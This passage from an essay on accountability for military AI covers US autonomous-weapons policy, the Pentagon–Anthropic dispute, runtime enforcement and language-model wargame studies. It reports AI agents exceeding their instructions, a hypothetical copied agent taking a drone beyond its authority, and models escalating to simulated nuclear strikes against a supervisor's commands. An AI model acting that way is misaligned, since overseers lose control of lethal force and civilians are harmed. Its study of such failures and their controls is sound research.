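The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" through which people exercise authority. Taken literally, this excludes machines from the chain, even if they assign tasks. The memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court against the government or its officers, so accountability under it runs upwards to superiors and the president.

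The defence secretary, whom the memorandum calls the Secretary of War, had 90 days to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09 and must then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. Three months later, there is no sign of a published replacement for the January 2023 version, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

People disagree about how much the directive needs to change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and told NOTUS he feared new policy would come before anyone had thought through its consequences. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Annual reviews would help keep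 the policy current, but investigators would then have to establish which version applied on the day of a strike and whether the unit had trained under it.

The same difficulty arises outside the United States. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American wording with the policies of other allies and offers five draft procedures for units to work from, because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. Until it does, the staff of whichever unit is using the machine may set the details of a limit.

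### The Senate's provisions

A law would be harder to rewrite than a directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

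The first phrase turns the directive's wording into a duty that concerns people as well as designs. The second is new to American policy. It resembles the title of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 4 June. The committee adopted large parts of Kelly's bill, but most of the committee's text follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

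According to Liang, the committee tried to specify what "appropriate" means. Its draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them adequate data for monitoring and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law and create a repository of incidents, including near misses. A separate provision would bar AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

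Nearly all of these are requirements for the machine. A weapon could meet every one and still be operated by a sergeant who has 30 screens and no time to look at most of them. NOTUS similarly complains that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like. But its account of the text suggests the bill would reach further than the directive, because it would also require human judgment when AI is used to plan attacks. That could include decision-support systems such as Maven.

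The draft would rely heavily on the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the framework sets conditions on expansion rather than trying to slow it. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) finds that the Senate proposals leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

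The House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, but left it more discretion than the Senate did. The committee's summary also lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so both chambers wanted better records of failure.

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate committee released a negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes as a product of its own June draft and the bill that the House passed on 22 July. The text is still a bill, and the committee's wording on human judgment is a June proposal that may have changed during the negotiations. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a statute on the human role in decisions about force. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged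 members to include strong safeguards in the bill.

### When the maker sets the limit

Armed forces usually expect manufacturers to meet limits rather than impose them; a rifle maker, for example, has no say in where soldiers fire. But a company that sells access to an AI model can restrict its use by contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep the technical means to alter or withdraw it later. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested whether a supplier may do any of this.

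Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, and negotiations failed. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

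The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in northern California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions that the Pentagon considered authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

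Neither ruling cancels the other, so the restrictions the Washington court upheld remain in force. Anthropic disagrees with the Washington decision and has said it is considering further review.

The case for the Pentagon begins with democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. If several suppliers each add conditions, a commander may have to check three contracts before she can plan a mission. She also needs tools she can rely on. A supplier that could disable a model during a battle would hold a veto over the operation despite being outside the chain of command.

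In Anthropic's favor, a company can hardly be indifferent to what others do with its product, and it may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. "Any lawful use" is also not a fixed limit, because much of the American restraint on autonomous weapons lies in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A company that agrees to every lawful use today therefore accepts whatever the department permits later. Anthropic's conditions were also narrow. NOTUS notes that Claude reportedly helped to plan around a thousand attacks in the first day of the war with Iran, and if people made the final decisions, that use would not have fallen under the ban on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted.

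A company's refusal to sell for some purpose is different from its power to interfere afterwards. When a supplier states a restriction before signing, the customer can buy from someone else, and nobody in the field is taken by surprise. Secret or sudden interference with a working system is much harder to defend. The appeals court's majority worried mainly about interference, whereas Anthropic had asked for a promise about use. The Pentagon could reply that a company with strong views about use has a motive to interfere, but a motive doesn't show that the company plans to do so.

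NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants.

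The rule is less clear about refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery. A model that refuses to choose targets without human approval does prevent the government from using it that way. But if the government tested the model, knew about the refusal and accepted it, the refusal looks more like a known product specification than interference.

A ban on remote shutdown also affects who must act when something goes wrong. Suppose a company's engineers discover that its deployed software mistakes ambulances for missile launchers in snow. They cannot switch it off without government approval, however sure they are. They can warn the government, and the duty to act then passes to whoever receives the warning. The memorandum does not say who that should be or set a deadline for a reply, so if a warning goes unanswered for a week, an inquiry will have to establish who received it.

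Setting or removing a limit therefore brings some responsibility for the effects. If a company insists on a restriction and soldiers die because a tool would not work, the company has to justify the restriction, but the officials who bought the tool knowing about the restriction also have much to explain. If the Pentagon insists on removing a safeguard, it cannot later argue that the supplier should have prevented the use that the safeguard covered. The supplier would still have to answer for any defect it knew about and hid. The Pentagon's public position leaves suppliers out. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That is plausible for the decision to use a tool, but less plausible for a fault that no operator could have found.

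### Building authority into the system

Most of the limits so far are written rules that someone has to make a machine follow. One way is to train the model to follow them, but it is hard to guarantee that this will work. Another is runtime enforcement, in which a separate program checks each action against a set of rules before it takes effect and blocks any action that breaks one. A lorry's speed limiter works similarly, holding the lorry to 90 kilometres an hour whatever the driver intends.

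Commercial products already do some of this for AI agents. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, runs each agent in an isolated compartment and can use separate hardware to quarantine any that tries to leave. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of how quickly the technical controls are maturing. In the valley, a similar layer could block an attack command for any target outside the box, even if the munition's own software had misread the order.

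A separate check is independent only to the extent that it uses different information from the munition. If the enforcement layer and the munition share a receiver, and the enemy feeds it a false position, both will wrongly place the target inside the box. The layer can also do little to enforce a rule that needs interpretation. It can compare two coordinates, but if it relies on the munition's classifier to identify the target as a launcher, it won't catch the classifier's mistakes.

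Blycha and colleagues point out that rules an organisation writes for its own agents can control which resources the agents reach, but do not establish the authority under which an agent acts. Current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to give it. The same problem arises with the sergeant dragging the edge of the box, who had a valid login but lacked the authority to move it.

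Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. An independent registry would list each AI system as a legal object and tie it to one or more identified people or organisations. Cryptographically secured digital legal instruments would define what the system may do, and software would check each act as it happened against those instruments and the law in force at that moment. Whoever held the authority could also revoke it, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch".

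For defence, AULA treats the mission plan as one of these legal instruments and fits the system into the chain of command through Australia's named Accountable Officers. Naming an officer would help after a mistaken strike, because an investigator would not have to begin by asking which of several hundred people was in charge of the software. In the valley, the plan would contain the box, the 40 minutes and the list of targets in a form that a machine could check, with a person's name attached to them before launch.

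Listing an officer in a registry is not enough to make that officer meaningfully responsible for a system. An officer listed for 4,000 systems may lack the time to understand them or the power to stop them, and would be easy to punish for failures they could not have prevented. To avoid this, a force would have to limit how many systems one officer can be responsible for, give that officer the power to withdraw them, and record what the officer knew about them when accepting responsibility.

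Blycha and colleagues argue that officials cannot use the unpredictability of AI agents as an excuse. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so the risk is foreseeable even if its exact form is not. A responsible official would therefore not deploy an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. The argument is based on civil law, mostly concerning companies and public bodies, and war differs in important ways. It still has moral force, because an officer who releases a machine knowing that it sometimes ignores its limits has accepted that risk on behalf of the people nearby.

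AULA is an untested design. The AULA paper lists a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation among the open questions, and counts the drafting of the instruments and defence use among the design's limits. Drafting may be the hardest part. The architecture separates clauses that a computer can apply mechanically, such as "not after 14:40", from those that require it to interpret meaning, such as "not if the harm to civilians would be excessive". Under the Joint Chiefs' rules, people may not decide whether harm would be excessive by a mechanical or numerical process alone. If a language model interprets such a clause, one fallible model will be checking another.

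### A machine that delegates to machines

The problem grows when an agent delegates part of its task to other agents. Blycha and colleagues count a copy that an agent makes of itself as another agent, and ask what the chain of command among agents is and what follows when one of them acts outside its authority. Suppose the commander authorises a planning agent to direct reconnaissance in the valley. The agent asks a second agent to find launchers. The second agent makes three copies of itself to save time, and one of the copies borrows a drone from a neighbouring brigade and sends it over a village outside the box. Every request came from a program with valid access, but nobody decided that the search should include the village.

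An obvious rule is that no agent can pass on more authority than it has, and that every limit on a task still applies when the task is handed on. Under that rule, the box would also have applied to the copy, and the enforcement layer should have refused the flight. Armies apply much the same rule to people, so a lieutenant who may not enter a village cannot send a corporal there instead.

Even a perfect version of this rule leaves a gap, because agents that each stay within a limit may together exceed it. If one agent passes its task to three others, and each new agent does the same, the fourth round has 81 agents. Suppose each of these directs one attack with a 1% chance of killing a civilian, and the commander has set 1% as the acceptable risk. Every agent has obeyed her, but if the risks are independent, there is about a 56% chance that at least one attack kills a civilian. She needed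 a limit on the total risk, which no agent can enforce by looking only at its own task.

A commander can reasonably answer for delegation that she knew about and limited. She might allow two further steps of delegation and no copies of the agent, and require the mission to stop when its cumulative risk reaches a fixed limit. If she gave permission without asking whether the agent could recruit others, she made a poor decision about delegation, like a captain who sends out a patrol without asking who is on it. If the maker added that ability in an update and told nobody, much of the responsibility moves to the maker and to the officials who allowed untested updates.

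### What a record can settle

All these divisions of responsibility depend on someone being able to find out later what happened. The Senate committee's draft would require records of the data and logic behind target choices. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which form part of Directive 3000.09, call for auditable methods and data sources. A full log of the valley mission might show that a munition classified a vehicle as a launcher with 91% confidence at 14:32, that it was 200 metres inside the box, and that it struck 11 seconds later.

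Critics can fairly object that such a log shows what happened but not who should answer for it. If the vehicle was a milk lorry, an investigator could identify the error from the log, but not whether the munition should have needed more than 91% confidence to attack, or who should have set a higher threshold. Even every image the munition recorded would not answer those questions.

The reply is to record authority as well as events. Alongside the classification, the record would show who set the threshold at 90%, what information about milk lorries that person had from the test reports, who approved the munition for this valley, and whether anyone changed a limit after launch and on what authority. An investigator can then compare what people did with what they had a duty to do. A human inquiry must still judge whether anyone failed in that duty, but without the record it may have to rely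 on the memories of people who have reason to fear its result.

Such records would also let investigators check whether a different limit would have changed the outcome. They might replay the mission with the threshold at 95% and find that the munition would not have struck the lorry. A replay can show that a control could have prevented a particular death, which matters if someone had proposed the control and someone else had rejected it. But it cannot show that the control would have been wise overall, because people choose cases that went wrong and so leave out the missions in which the stricter threshold would have let a real launcher escape and fire. Replays also do not show how people would have adapted to the stricter threshold. For example, a commander who knew that each munition was less likely to strike might have sent twelve of them.

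Whoever controls the records can shape the inquiry. A unit that keeps its own logs can lose them, and a supplier may regard the logic of its model as a trade secret. The independent registry in AULA would at least keep the record of who held authority out of the hands of the people under investigation. In war, much of the rest will be secret, so a record may let a general hold a colonel to account while the milk lorry driver's family learns nothing. Operators are also less likely to report near misses if each report can end a career. Civil aviation reduces this problem by keeping many safety reports separate from disciplinary proceedings. A military repository could do the same, provided that the protection covers honest reports of mistakes but not the strikes themselves.

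## Who may decide to escalate

Suppose the eastern edge of the commander's box in the valley runs along an international border. A missile launcher drives across the border with a loitering munition close behind. The neighbouring state has stayed out of the war so far, but it has a powerful ally. A strike on its soil would destroy one more launcher, but it might also bring that state and its ally into the war.

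In everyday speech, "escalate" can mean either intensifying a conflict or referring a decision to someone more senior. Here, "escalation" means only the first, and "referral" means the second, because the two often have opposite effects. If the munition holds fire and refers the decision, it may reach a general or a minister who decides that one launcher isn't worth a wider war. If it follows the launcher and fires, the war may widen without anyone having chosen to widen it.

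### Thresholds and signals

In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, running from a diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war. Some rungs are thresholds, which both sides treat as a change in the kind of war they are fighting. The first shot and the first use of a nuclear weapon are thresholds, and crossing a border often is too. One strike 200 metres beyond the valley could therefore change far more than twenty strikes of the same size just inside it.

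Military actions also carry messages. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that deterrence requires a state not only to have weapons but also to communicate its resolve and limit its own freedom to back down, as Payne (2026) explains in *AI Arms and Influence*. Restraint can be a message too. By stopping at the border, the commander's government signals that the neighbouring state can stay out of the war. An essay in Just Security points out that people tend to assume intention where none exists, so if a stray munition struck the neighbour, the neighbour would probably think the government had decided to attack.

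Senior or political leaders usually keep decisions about thresholds for themselves, and the Korean War shows why. General Douglas MacArthur wanted to bomb bases in China. President Truman refused, partly because he feared a war with the Soviet Union, and dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general publicly challenged the policy. MacArthur may have judged the military effect of the bombing correctly, but the decision also depended on how Moscow would react, whether Europe would be left exposed and how much the American public would bear, all of which were outside his responsibility as a commander.

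The case for reserving decisions about escalation for political leaders is that a wider war puts the whole country at risk, and its citizens can remove a president but not a general. This holds even if political leaders are no wiser than generals. They can judge badly too, because they are far from the fighting, and a leader who is afraid of looking weak may escalate when a general would not.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

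Escalation is deliberate when a leader knowingly crosses a threshold. If a president orders a strike across the border to frighten a neighbouring country's ally, she is responsible for widening the war, even if software recommended the strike. Anyone who gave her a recommendation they knew to be unreliable shares the blame.

Escalation is inadvertent when a leader chooses an action without realising that the enemy will see it as crossing a threshold. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. China had warned that it would intervene, but American leaders discounted the warning, and China entered the war. Those leaders were responsible for the advance and for discounting the warning. China's leaders were responsible for their decision to fight, since a provocation does not force anyone to respond.

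Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody in authority chose. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombing caused a serious crisis between the United States and China, but they did not go to war. The people mainly responsible for an accident like this are those who should have prevented it, such as those who identified the target and those who failed to check it.

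If the munition crosses the border by itself, the strike may be an accident, but someone still chose to use the munition next to a border. As with the evacuation vehicle's detour, much depends on what the commander knew. If she knew that the munition might pursue a launcher across the border, she risked escalation, which she may not have had the authority to do.

James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, imagined a larger failure of this kind for the European Leadership Network. In his fictional crisis, China invades Taiwan in 2027. Some of its drones receive a warning about an American carrier group. They are low on power and out of contact with their controllers, so they attack without a human decision and disable the carrier. The United States bombs a naval base that houses Chinese nuclear submarines. China strikes American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon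 high above the Pacific near Hawaii.

The story shows how people could approve every later step while responding to an attack that nobody had chosen, but it can't show that such a sequence is likely. Johnson's article *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) concludes more generally that confining AI to tactical decisions would do little to contain its strategic effects. That seems too strong, because a rule to hold fire when out of contact would have stopped the imagined crisis at the start, despite the rule's weakness against jamming.

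### When referral is worth the delay

Referring a decision takes time, and some decisions can't wait. A simple model can help show when referral is worth the delay. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and no armed force is known to use it.

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is a mistake, *r* the share of mistakes that a human reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a mistake, and *D* the loss from the delay. Referring the action to the reviewer prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so referral is worthwhile when this exceeds *D*.

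Suppose 2% of the strikes that the munition proposes near the border are mistakes, each mistake causes 1,000 units of harm, and each delay for review causes 5. A reviewer who catches half the mistakes prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 units of harm per referral, which is more than the delay causes. A reviewer who catches only a tenth prevents 2 units, which is less. Referral breaks even when the reviewer catches a quarter of the mistakes. Its value therefore depends on how good the reviewer is, and people often miss errors in a machine's output.

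The result changes if a mistake could start a major war. With a loss of 1,000,000 units, even a reviewer who catches one mistake in a thousand saves 20 units per referral. Delay can also cause enormous losses, for example if missiles are on their way and a commander will soon lose the means to respond. Nobody has good estimates of either loss, so the model cannot settle arguments about nuclear weapons.

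It also leaves out a reviewer's other kind of error, blocking an action that was right. If the better reviewer wrongly stops 5% of sound strikes and each one costs 100 units, that adds 4.9 to the cost of referral. The total cost is then 9.9, which almost cancels the saving of 10. The model also treats *p* as known, but the machine may have to estimate it, and a machine that is wrong about a target may be wrong about its own confidence too.

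Above all, the model leaves out who has the authority to decide. If the reviewer never catches anything, *r* is zero, and under the model the machine should always act without asking. But a surgeon who can predict perfectly that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, because the decision belongs to the patient. Similarly, a machine that widens a war takes a decision that belongs to someone else, even if that person would have agreed. A leader can be the right person to ask even if she is not good at finding the machine's mistakes, because she must answer to citizens and other governments for the war.

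### How language models play wargames

Software can also influence escalation by advising people with the authority to escalate. To study what language models might advise, researchers have mostly had them play wargames.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

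All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of its actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. The rate was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual extra training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in a wargame about a US crisis with China near Taiwan. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised the US president, and three GPT models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were poor at imitating differences between people. For example, simulated pacifists behaved much like simulated sociopaths.

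One option in that game was to hold fire unless the president approved, which is a rule of referral. Some briefings gave the president's intent as a list of priorities: to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-4 chose the referral option less often when it was given this list.

Payne tested newer models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash leading rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes short of an all-out attack. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

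| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes both choices and accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally moving up the ladder by one to three rungs, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A human leader in GPT-5.2's position could truthfully deny having chosen all-out war, but would still have to explain choosing an action that one accident could turn into all-out war.

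GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Opponents stepped back after nuclear threats and attacks only 25% of the time.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports different results from Payne's. Its AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and found ways to avoid war. They did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and their players could make any move instead of choosing from a list, so they do not know what caused the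 difference from Payne's results. If the objective caused it, whoever writes the objective may already have largely decided whether to escalate.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on single questions instead of games. The questions covered 76 crisis scenarios, along with others on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which state the model was advising and asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. On average, the models recommended either using or threatening to use them in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

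The same model often changed its advice when asked again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who has already made a decision could therefore keep asking until the model recommends it, and then cite the software as support.

Nuclear use occurred in 95% of games but in under 2% of answers partly because each game includes many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The remaining difference presumably comes from the models, the rules and the presence of an opponent who hits back.

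### From play to advice

The rules of these games often reward escalation. In Payne's game, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that escalated was therefore often playing well. It might advise a real president differently, because she would have reasons to avoid nuclear war that the games' scoring left out.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) designed a game in which a nuclear launch always won and the victim could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in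 Japanese. Most of the nine models launched in nearly every case, whatever the language.

These percentages show that the choice of language can change a model's advice, though few officers would regard that choice as a decision about war. The percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

Users can also change a model's behaviour on purpose. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%, and asking it to consider de-escalation first cut the score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they measured only how much the model escalated, not whether its nations achieved their aims, so a model that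 always recommended surrender would also score well. Because a few dozen words made such a difference, their result puts more responsibility on whoever writes the instructions.

The models would be easier to judge if more studies compared them with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, by Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), compares six models with students in the same simulated crises. Each model made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54% of cases in the first round, but in only 16 to 33% in the second. The students also chose more severe actions in the second round, so some of the escalation in these games may come from how a simulated crisis unfolds. Students may not choose as presidents would, however, and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has no human comparison.

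A system that can act by itself might also refer a decision and then ignore the reply. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 models, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. Training a system to ask is not enough if it can still act without approval, so runtime enforcement outside the model has to prevent it from firing unless the reply permits it.

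Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame played by language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence that the use is safe. He would use the games to look for failures. That seems the right way to read the evidence so far. If a model ignores a supervisor in a game, its developers have found a fault they need to fix, but good behavior in a game tells them much less about what the model would do in a crisis that no designer imagined.

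### Petrov and the value of discretion

People who want to keep humans in nuclear decisions often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it.

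Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to report what the system showed, and he could use his judgment only in deciding what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system was also new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he was never certain that the alarm was false.

The Petrov case shows that a person can catch a machine's error by asking what purpose the reported event would serve. A first strike with five missiles made no sense, because it would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The case also shows that a human can be valuable well below the level at which leaders make the final decision. If Petrov had passed on the alarm as genuine, his superiors would have had only minutes to find the mistake themselves.

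But the case doesn't prove that he prevented a nuclear war, since his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. It also doesn't show how often people in his position would judge correctly. Payne points out that we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, so the record may make human restraint look more reliable than it is. Human discretion has also led to disaster. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

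Discretion is most useful before anyone knows which rule to write. A defender of automation could add that engineers can now turn Petrov's reasoning into a rule, such as "do not report an attack of fewer than ten missiles until radar confirms it", but they know what the rule should cover because he used his judgement first. An enemy who learned of the rule might also attack with nine missiles. We cannot estimate from one night in 1983 how often situations without a suitable rule will arise.

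### Rules for nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Although the statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, it gave two rivals a shared position on one escalation threshold. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some form of this commitment.

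In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. This statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition, and a 2023 bill to require human oversight of nuclear launches did not become law.

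The Senate's proposed ban on AI in launch decisions would go further. Its effect would depend on the meaning of "decide", the word NOTUS uses to describe the ban. It would clearly bar a program from launching a missile, but probably not from ranking the president's options or reporting to her that an attack was under way.

That gap matters because a person can make the final decision based on false information. The Soviet system of 1983 would have complied with such a ban, because its satellites only reported an attack and left the decision to people. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information, none of which requires a machine to make the decision.

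The ban would still be worth having because it would keep authority with someone who can answer for its use and rule out the worst form of delegation. But to protect the president's judgement as well as her authority, Congress would also need rules for warning systems and advice. These could require independent confirmation of an attack, or require staff to tell her which parts of an assessment came from a model.

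### When a machine causes the incident

Suppose the munition destroys the launcher on the neighbour's soil, and the commander's government explains that nobody ordered it to cross the border. Whether this calms the neighbour may depend on how people judge machines. Just Security describes research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an incident caused by an AI-directed system than after a similar human error, such as the accidental shooting down of an aircraft. Those who favoured retaliation seemed to want to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions.

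This is weak evidence of how states behave, because experts in a hypothetical crisis do not face the losses that real retaliation could bring, and a government may have other reasons for accepting an excuse. The finding still makes moral sense. A pilot's mistake may be one person's lapse, but a government that gives a machine the power to attack has made a policy choice, and the victims can reasonably hold it responsible.

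Governments may also give their rivals mixed messages about automation. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. A government could therefore be tempted to announce before a crisis that its machines will respond automatically. If the machines then fired by accident, rivals would find it much harder to believe the government's claim that it never meant them to.

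Even a purely human error can be hard to explain to the other side. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States apologised and paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed an officer, but China still did not accept that the bombing was a mistake. In the munition's case, the commander's government could at least show its neighbour the limits it had set, the flight record and the name of the official who approved the weapon for use near a border. But this would mean revealing military secrets, and the government would have to decide quickly, before the neighbour's ally chose its response.

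## Whether a machine that meets the rules can also be responsible

Suppose the munition in the valley never reaches the border but stays inside its box, finds a launcher with ten minutes to spare, detects nobody nearby and destroys the launcher. It has kept within every limit the commander set, yet nobody would give it a medal, or court-martial it if it had hit a milk lorry instead. Many writers on military AI think this reaction is correct, because following the rules does not make a machine responsible for what it does.

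Their view rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Complying with a rule is a matter of behaviour. Anything that acts within the rule complies with it.
2. Being responsible for an act takes more. A responsible agent understands the reasons for and against the act, controls its own conduct, and can answer for what it did and face sanctions.
3. Present machines lack at least one of these capacities.
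4. So a present machine can comply with rules without being responsible for anything it does.

Carroll's claim in The Forge that responsibility "cannot be automated" is broader, because it covers every machine anyone might build. The narrower version is easier to defend, but each of its premises needs more support.

### Rules and standards

Some rules, such as a no-strike list or a time limit, are easy to check. Complying with them is only a matter of behaviour, so a munition can keep to its 40-minute limit as well as any soldier, whether or not it cares about the limit.

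Much of the law of war consists of standards, which someone has to apply by judgment. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". People who plan an attack must also take "all feasible precautions" to spare civilians. Suppose an enemy launcher is parked beside a farmhouse where a family of five is sleeping. Software might estimate that a strike would kill three of them, but there is no common measure for comparing three civilian deaths with the destruction of one launcher. The commander has to judge what the launcher could do tomorrow and whether she can wait until it drives away.

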